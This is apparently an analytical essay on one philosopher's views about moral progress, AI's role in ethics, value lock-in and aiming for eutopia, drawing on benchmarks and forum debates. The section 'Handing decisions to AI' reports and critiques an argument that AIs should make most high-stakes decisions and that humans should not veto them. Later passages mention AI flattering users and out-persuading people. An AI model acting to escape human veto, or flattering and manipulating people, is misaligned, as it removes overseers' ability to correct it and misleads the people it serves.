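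AI systems also inherit starting points. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) compared two language models from different eras on moral questions that would have made sense before 1930. The models gave opposite answers on ten of twelve topics. The researchers had picked contested topics, so the result doesn't measure how much the eras disagree overall, but it does suggest that a model's moral views depend heavily on when its training texts were written.

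That is a problem for reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together, which Ruiz expects AI to apply. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), earlier formal models of the method handled only very simple sets of beliefs. The paper offers a version that works with language models and associates greater coherence with greater accuracy. Researchers can measure that association where they know the right answers, but in ethics they would have to assume it.

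### Two proposals for checking AI philosophy

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* and was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs able to find the right answers to important moral questions. He discusses two main ways to test such AIs.

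The first is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions. Once some AIs reason better than people, they grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. The first step may already be in place. In a blind test reported in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophers gave AI answers an average of 4.1 for depth, against 3.6 for answers by human experts. But Adelstein concedes that the ideal Kantian might reason exactly as well as the ideal utilitarian. In that case the process would produce ever better advocates for both theories without deciding between them.

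The second proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would then see which AI does best at mathematics, science and forecasting, and trust its answers about ethics. This works only if the ways of reasoning that lead to truth in those fields also do so in ethics.

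Some evidence comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which rates arguments instead of conclusions because philosophy has no answer key. It contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory and other subjects, with expert ratings of how central, strong, correct and clear each critique is. One position is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, so he ought to marry Madeline. One bad critique of this argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the moral assumption is in the second. The human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

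Cooper and colleagues also measured how often models put two critiques in the wrong order, counting worse mistakes more heavily. Random guessing scored 0.173 and GPT-5, the best model, scored 0.080. Newer models generally did better, which is encouraging for Shulman's plan. All the models tested are now at least a year old. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, and sometimes made its judgments worse. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning on maths and coding, and it doesn't carry over to philosophy. If so, success in fields where answers can be checked is a poor guide to skill in ethics. The scores also depend heavily on Cooper's judgment, since she rated nearly all the critiques and the researchers ranked the models against her ratings.

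### Tests of moral reasoning

Other researchers have tested moral reasoning more directly. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how well an AI analyses 1,000 moral cases. Leading models met only about 60–75% of them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argued that the comparison was unfair because the experts had listed considerations while the models had written essays. Zhu and Lazar asked three frontier models to write criteria for 100 of the cases, and the models' lists captured 83.6–89.0% of what the experts had included. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After AI models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

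These results show that models can list the considerations that matter in a moral case, but not that they can weigh them well. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. The small model Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2% of the experts' considerations, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test may be too easy to separate good moral reasoners from poor ones.

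Zhu and Lazar also counted the points each side missed, which bears more directly on whether AI could go beyond people. In 100 cases, models made 5,748 points that the humans missed, and humans made 2,542 that the models missed. But the largest group of the models' extra points, 2,559, concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as stating a dilemma in a balanced way. On consequences, harms and benefits, the humans were slightly ahead, by 917 points to 878. The models were more thorough, but these results show little sign of new ethical ideas.

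Ruiz treats consistency as a strength of AI. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested consistency by asking models to apply a single moral theory to three differently framed versions of the same scenario. With AI and human annotators, they translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and scenario. But the models were small open ones, so the figures are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Some contradictions may also reflect real differences between the questions, since reframing a scenario slightly changed its moral tension.

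*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found nearly the opposite problem. The models' level of moral reasoning was almost uniform across six dilemmas, with a consistency score above 0.90, compared with typical human scores below 0.60. The paper interprets this as insensitivity to context. The two findings are compatible, because a model can justify its answers in the same style across dilemmas while its conclusions change with the wording.

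In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad argues that recent models have grasped what it means to be good, beyond merely mirroring human values. He thinks question-and-answer tests can't capture this, and says his confidence in the idea returned after long conversations with the models. His opponent replies that the models contradict themselves when the prompt changes. Ruiz's sorting problem also applies to Davidad's evidence, because the systems he is judging helped to persuade him.

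### Handing decisions to AI

Ruiz predicts only that AI will help develop ethical theories. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which Forethought published in June, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves, provided they are first aligned, coherent, good at philosophy, tested on less important decisions and willing to revise their values.

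Like Ruiz, Adelstein thinks the right answer in population ethics may be one that people find repugnant. He also thinks the stakes are enormous. For example, critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold. He suggests that the best possible world on such a theory might achieve about 1% of the value available according to total utilitarianism, and that the best world for a total utilitarian might be bad on the critical-level view. If there are no moral facts, he wants AIs to act as a parliament of the theories people would hold after ideal reflection, with perhaps half the votes going to total utilitarians.

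He rejects a compromise in which AIs advise and people decide, because he expects people to ignore advice they dislike. He thinks that if people learned they ought to create a world like Z, they probably wouldn't do it. He compares a human veto over AI decisions to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But everyone knows Carlsen is better than the beginner from the results of chess games, and ethics has no such results. Adelstein says people could find out whether an AI had found objective values by asking it, once they are confident in its philosophical ability. This requires measuring that ability, and the existing tests are nowhere near good enough.

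A commenter on the LessWrong draft points out that an AI that found the moral truth would also have to be motivated to act on it, and that the truth might not favour keeping humans alive. More generally, a moral truth would have to exist, and a civilisation would have to find it, accept it even if it was unwelcome, apply it correctly and never abandon it. If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third. The conditions probably aren't independent, since a civilisation wise enough to find the truth may also be good at applying it. But competition could favour groups that simply want to expand over groups that stop to work out what is right.

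Adelstein agrees that, without deliberate steering, the values that spread best will win, and he sees this as a reason to put reflective AIs in charge. Yet those AIs would face the same competition unless someone prevented others from building more ruthless ones. He proposes tight restrictions on who may create powerful AI, but people would have to agree on these and enforce them before the reflective AIs took over.

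This objection is weaker against Ruiz because his prediction is about moral theories, not whether people will follow them. But his own account of past reforms supports the objection. He thinks the argument against slavery was simple, and that slaveowners resisted it for generations because they profited from slavery.

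## How to keep values open to correction

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is very hard. Slaveowners delayed abolition for generations but had no way to prevent it forever. A future society might be able to prevent such changes permanently. In his February 2024 forum post, Ruiz argued that people today would not want to live under the racist, sexist and speciesist values of their ancestors, so they should not permanently impose their own values on their descendants. He thinks people today are probably committing moral atrocities they have not even considered.

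Ruiz is probably right that some wrongs go undetected. A society that faces 20 independent moral questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each, has only a 12% chance of being right on all of them. History also supports his view. According to *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, most people since agriculture began have lived amid slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't recognise them as wrongs.

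A society whose values are open to correction can also drop good ones, and Ruiz expects relapses. In *PhD on Moral Progress*, he asks how to "secure" moral progress as well as how to speed it up, and securing a right means making it hard for later majorities to remove. He could reconcile this with openness to correction by entrenching the means of correction, such as free speech and elections, more firmly than any particular moral conclusion. Someone who thinks free speech does more harm than good would still object to entrenching it.

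Until now, rulers have died and their successors have changed course. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can, could remove this limit. AGI could perfectly preserve a detailed specification of someone's values and run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will shrink by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

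The economist Robin Hanson objects to MacAskill's remedy in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. To stop one culture from gradually crowding out the others, MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could entrench its own values instead. (Hanson also doubts that anything would last for ever, because he expects competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years.)

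### The order in which progress happens

Ruiz has said little about lock-in through AI. When a reader asked him in 2023 about AI systems that keep improving morally, he said he wasn't an expert but would be excited to see researchers use theories of cultural evolution to make AI values "dynamic and evolving (rather than static)". Cultural evolution is the process by which ideas vary, spread and die out. Since bad ideas can spread too, evolving values would need some test besides popularity, and he didn't propose one.

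The philosopher Toby Ord argues that speeding up all progress equally brings dangers sooner as well as benefits. Ruiz therefore favours differential progress, which means speeding up protective technologies, institutions and values relative to dangerous technologies. If a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, bringing both forward by five years still leaves people exposed for ten years. Bringing only the defence forward by ten years would close that gap.

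In another 2023 comment, again as a non-expert, he applied this to AI development. He wanted developers to shift effort from capabilities to safety, without stopping capabilities work, and to use language models to help with alignment. They could shift back once they had solved alignment, perhaps years or decades later. He guessed that runaway AI was a bigger risk than malicious actors catching up, but he didn't know by how much.

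Ruiz de Lira wants to speed up moral progress, among other things, but he thinks technology has driven more moral change than ideology has. If growing wealth made abolition and suffrage easier, then slowing all technology might slow moral progress too. This is less of a concern for something like an engineered pandemic, since we would lose very little by delaying it.

### The overlap heuristic

Someone who suspects that current values are mistaken still has to make decisions. In the LSE essay, Ruiz offers policymakers a rule for doing this without knowing which moral theory is true. This overlap heuristic tells them to act where many plausible theories agree. His examples of such theories are consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which is about duties; contractualism, which is about principles people could agree to; and virtue ethics, which is about character.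 The policymaker asks three things about a practice:

1. Does any plausible theory judge it deeply wrong? If so, pause before going ahead.
2. Do nearly all of them judge it deeply wrong? If so, it may well be an atrocity, and the policymaker should urgently try to stop it.
3. Do many of them see a large moral benefit in changing it at low cost? If so, make the change.

(The essay is not quite consistent about the second threshold. In one place "many" theories are enough.)

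Ruiz illustrates the idea with slavery, whose wrongness he calls "overdetermined". Even if someone refuted both utilitarianism and Kantianism, contractualists and virtue ethicists would still have reasons to condemn slavery.

Factory farming clearly fails the first test, because a consequentialist who counts animal suffering will condemn it. It probably fails the second too. Virtue ethicists can object to the cruelty, deontologists to treating an animal as a mere tool, and contractualists can ask which rules people would choose if they didn't know what species they would be born into. Ruiz also considers the benefits minor, since people mostly gain a taste they enjoy. But the second result depends on which versions of the theories count. Kant thought that people have direct duties only to rational beings, and many contractualists leave animals out because they can't make agreements. If those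 versions count, the theories no longer almost all condemn factory farming, though cruelty may still be wrong for other reasons.

Open borders are a harder case. Ruiz argues that birthplace is morally arbitrary under many theories, although it heavily affects a person's well-being and opportunities. He adds that giving up a luxury is a much smaller loss than the gain to someone in dire need. He concludes that this "might justify" global redistribution or much more open borders. But people who agree that birthplace is arbitrary can still disagree about immigration. For a consequentialist, the answer depends on how migration would affect both countries. Communitarians think a political community may choose its members, and Rawls declined to extend his theory of justice across nations in the way Ruiz would like. The third test requires the loss to be small, but the two sides disagree about how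 large it would be. The first test isn't much help either. Ruiz applies it to allowing a situation to continue as well as to changing it, and keeping borders closed is wrong under one plausible theory while opening them is wrong under another, so the policymaker should pause before doing either.

This problem extends beyond immigration. Forethought lists moral views on which today's world is already a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to millions of children dying from preventable diseases, conservatives to falling marriage and birth rates, and socialists to extreme inequality. If all these views are plausible, policymakers applying the first test would have to pause over nearly everything. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which views to exclude, and the heuristic includes no method for doing so.

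Ruiz gives ethicists a central role in finding the consensus, but they may share a bias. Suppose that each of four theories has a 30% chance of wrongly implying that a harmless practice is immoral. If their errors are independent, all four will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. But if the errors all come from the same intuition, all four will be wrong together 30% of the time, and their agreement will be no better evidence than one theory alone.

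Shared bias can also make theories permit something terrible. Ruiz says that the most plausible versions of these theories condemn slavery, but philosophers now consider a version plausible partly because it condemns slavery. Aristotle, the most important source of virtue ethics, defended it. An Athenian policymaker consulting the respected theories of the time might have found little reason to end slavery. The heuristic is therefore good at exposing wrongs that theorists condemn and the public tolerates, such as factory farming, but much worse at finding the atrocities that nobody has considered, which are the ones that make lock-in so dangerous.

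The heuristic also fits awkwardly with Ruiz's prediction that ethics will need AI. He expects some AI-made moral systems to depart from common sense and be right. Yet he recommends the heuristic partly because a consensus is more likely to be right than "a particular or fringe moral view". A correct new theory would begin as a fringe view, as the Repugnant Conclusion is now, with few supporters other than total utilitarians.

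The three tests ease this conflict, because a single plausible theory can justify a pause but not a large new programme. If an AI made a good case that some computer programs suffer, policymakers would have a reason to stop and investigate. If it argued that they should replace a flourishing population with a much larger one whose lives are barely worth living, they would have to wait until other theories agreed. This difference seems sensible. Ruiz admits that the heuristic will sometimes do worse than following utilitarianism or Kantianism. But counting theories also becomes less reliable once AI can produce them easily, because an AI could write 50 versions of one theory and make a fringe view look like a consensus.

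### The ship and the island

Ruiz returned to these questions in a 2026 forum exchange. In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) announced a week of discussion, starting on 20 April, about a Forethought series on improving the futures in which humanity survives. Moorhouse answered questions in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, which Ruiz joined slightly late.

The series is about how to reach eutopia, a future close to the best that could be achieved. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the threshold at 90% of the value of a future in which things go exceptionally well. They think few futures meet it, because one flaw can ruin a future that is excellent in other ways. In a simple model, they score a future from 0 to 1 on each of several factors and multiply the scores. A society that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its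 value is about 0.07. The fifth factor might be how the society treats digital minds, or whether it has the right account of well-being.

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare reaching eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. Ruiz accepts that the island is small on most plausible theories, but he prefers to think of society as a ship already moving through better and worse regions of the sea. For him, the priority is to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions, even though it will probably never reach the island. His approach, which he calls moral niche construction, is for people to reshape institutions, technologies and their own moral psychology so that society moves towards better values. He mentions AI moral decision-makers and bioenhancement, the use of biological technology to improve people, as possible tools.

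He then asked why anyone should aim for the island when Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to miss it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, they consider whether people might come to share the right moral view and act on it, or whether compromise between people with different views might be enough. Ruiz reads them as pessimistic about both. If people will probably miss the island whether or not they aim for it, he would rather choose the approach that makes life better along the way.

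Moorhouse agreed that the island analogy could mislead. People can ask how well things are going on the ship, the good futures may not form a separate region, and the value of the voyage may depend on its route. He denied that anyone should do whatever maximises the chance of a great future. That might mean centralising power and hoping that whoever held it would choose well, which would do great harm if they chose badly. He proposed the looser rule that it is generally worth considering whether an action makes great futures more likely. He hoped that pursuing great futures and improving ordinary ones would involve similar actions in practice. Concentrated power, for example, looks bad for both.

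The disagreement is also smaller than the two pictures suggest. Good navigation is already one of the conditions for success in the island analogy. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill also introduces "viatopia", an intermediate state that puts society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, just as a good education helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. This concept is even closer to Ruiz's ship. The remaining dispute is whether anyone needs to aim for the island. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a ship is unlikely to reach it if the crew doesn't care about getting there.

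### When a long shot is worth it

An invented example can test Ruiz's argument. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and today's society is worth 20. Improving the ship raises society's value to 60 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it at 20, so its average value is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52. Eutopia is worth 1,000, and a failed attempt to reach it leaves society at 20. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its average value is 20 + 980p, which is higher than that of improving the ship when p is above about 3.3%.

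Aiming for eutopia can therefore be the better bet even if it fails 96% of the time. Ruiz is right that both approaches will probably miss the island, but this doesn't settle which is better. He also needs to know how bad it is to aim for the island and miss:

| Value if the attempt fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3% |
| 0 | 5.2% |
| −100 | 13.8% |
| −1,000 | 52.6% |

Ruiz joked that if you shoot for the moon and miss, you drift in empty space and die rather than landing among the stars. The joke depends on failure being much worse than staying put, which is plausible for a plan that centralises power but not for one that spends a little more on moral philosophy.

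The two approaches can also overlap. Suppose the improved ship does well in 80 cases out of 100, and 2 of those 80 later lead to eutopia. Its average value rises to 70.8, and a direct attempt would then need a 5.2% chance of success. Ruiz could defend his approach by arguing that a society with better institutions is more likely to find the island later.

Much also depends on the figure of 1,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles, so these numbers mean that a 6% chance of eutopia and a 94% chance of extinction is exactly as good as a guaranteed future worth 60. Anyone appalled by that gamble should doubt that eutopia is worth so much more than a very good society. Ruiz can't easily doubt this because he leans towards total utilitarianism, which makes a vast and happy future worth enormously more than a small one. If eutopia were worth a billion, a chance of about 1 in 30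 million would be enough. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of enormous value decide everything, and Ruiz asked whether the case for aiming at the island was fanatical. Moorhouse replied that the plan with the highest expected value might not be the right one. Ruiz could agree, but he would then give up the usual utilitarian way of making decisions under uncertainty.

### A peak in the wrong direction

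Near the end of the exchange, Ruiz recommended the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which casts doubt on Moorhouse's hope that the two approaches will agree. In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) imagines a society with four areas: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. A market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote can run each area, which gives 81 possible societies. At present, a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets run the other three areas. A democratic socialist scores this society at 50 and the socialist ideal at 100. That ideal keeps the market for private goods and puts everything else to a vote.

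Putting public goods to a vote would make the society more like the ideal. But the market would still set incomes, and if the rich could buy influence over the vote, the score might fall to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes instead might raise the score to 60, but would make the society less like the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". It arises because the effect of changing one institution depends on the others, and it becomes almost certain as the number of connected institutions grows.

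Gaus's main reason for caution, which supports Ruiz, is that people understand societies like their own far better than distant ones, so they are more likely to be wrong about the ideal than about the next step. As they approach the ideal, they may discover that it isn't what they wanted. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) adds Gaus's point that a diverse society can see more of the alternatives, but its members disagree about what to look for.

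The same model shows a danger in Ruiz's approach. A society that accepts only immediate improvements will climb to the nearest peak and stay there, because every way down looks like a loss. Ruiz recommends peaks that are high, easy to reach and "resilient". Resilience protects a good society from collapse, but it also makes it harder to cross a valley to a better one. A peak that is resilient enough becomes a form of value lock-in. To keep correction possible, a society would need to tolerate some changes that make things worse for a while.

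The "experiments in living" that Ruiz recommends are one way to keep values open to correction. A town can try an unfamiliar institution that might make life worse before making it better, without subjecting the whole country to it. But some changes only work on a national scale, so a town can't test them.

### Whether AI decision-makers could lock values in

The term "niche construction" comes from biology, where it means that organisms change their surroundings and so the pressures on their descendants, as beavers do by building dams. Ruiz says he is defending moral niche construction in his own work. The summary of his July 2026 paper doesn't use the term, but whistleblower laws and provisional protection for beings of uncertain status would fit it. The idea resembles Sauer's proposal in *Butchering Benevolence* to work around people's psychology through institutions, but Ruiz would change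 the psychology too. He was less enthusiastic about changing it in 2023, when he called a book arguing for moral enhancement "not fully convincing".

Both tools he names carry a risk of lock-in. In a forum post about *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and lasting self-modification among developments that could have extremely persistent effects. Bioenhancement could be hard to reverse because the people it changed would judge the results. For example, if one generation made its children more obedient, the children might sincerely approve of the change.

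AI decision-makers could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose courts and hospitals adopt the same few systems because these make fewer obvious mistakes than people do. Any moral error the systems share would then affect every decision they make. Officials would lose practice making these judgments themselves, and they might ask the same systems to assess complaints and help train the next version. By then, few people would be able to notice the error.

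Moorhouse also suggested in the thread that AI might produce something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear, because developers have no agreed set of right answers to train it on. Such a system would entrench the values people already have. Another commenter warned that AI might become better at persuading people than at philosophy, and so slow philosophical progress. Someone replied that philosophy could benefit more from AI than the experimental sciences do, since it needs only thought, and that AI systems had been pretty good at it so far. But if AI did become better at persuasion than at philosophy, speeding up AI would be the opposite of the differential progress Ruiz wants.

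AI could also make correction easier. A government can replace a program faster than a generation of judges, and it can run several programs with different moral assumptions to see where their results differ. Technology that preserves values could also preserve a commitment to revising them. The risk of lock-in therefore depends largely on who can replace the systems and whether they can still judge when to do so. Countries could use different systems, give each a fixed term and keep people trained to do the same work. These safeguards would let people overrule bad moral judgments, but also good ones they dislike.

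Some people would not regard permanent human control as openness. Moorhouse contrasts those who think a great future must keep recognisably human values with those who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Ruiz hasn't said in the exchange which side he is on. He mentions AI decision-makers only in a parenthesis, and doesn't say whether they would give advice or have the final say. His argument against lock-in gives him a reason to start with advice, since a society can stop taking advice more easily than it can take power back.
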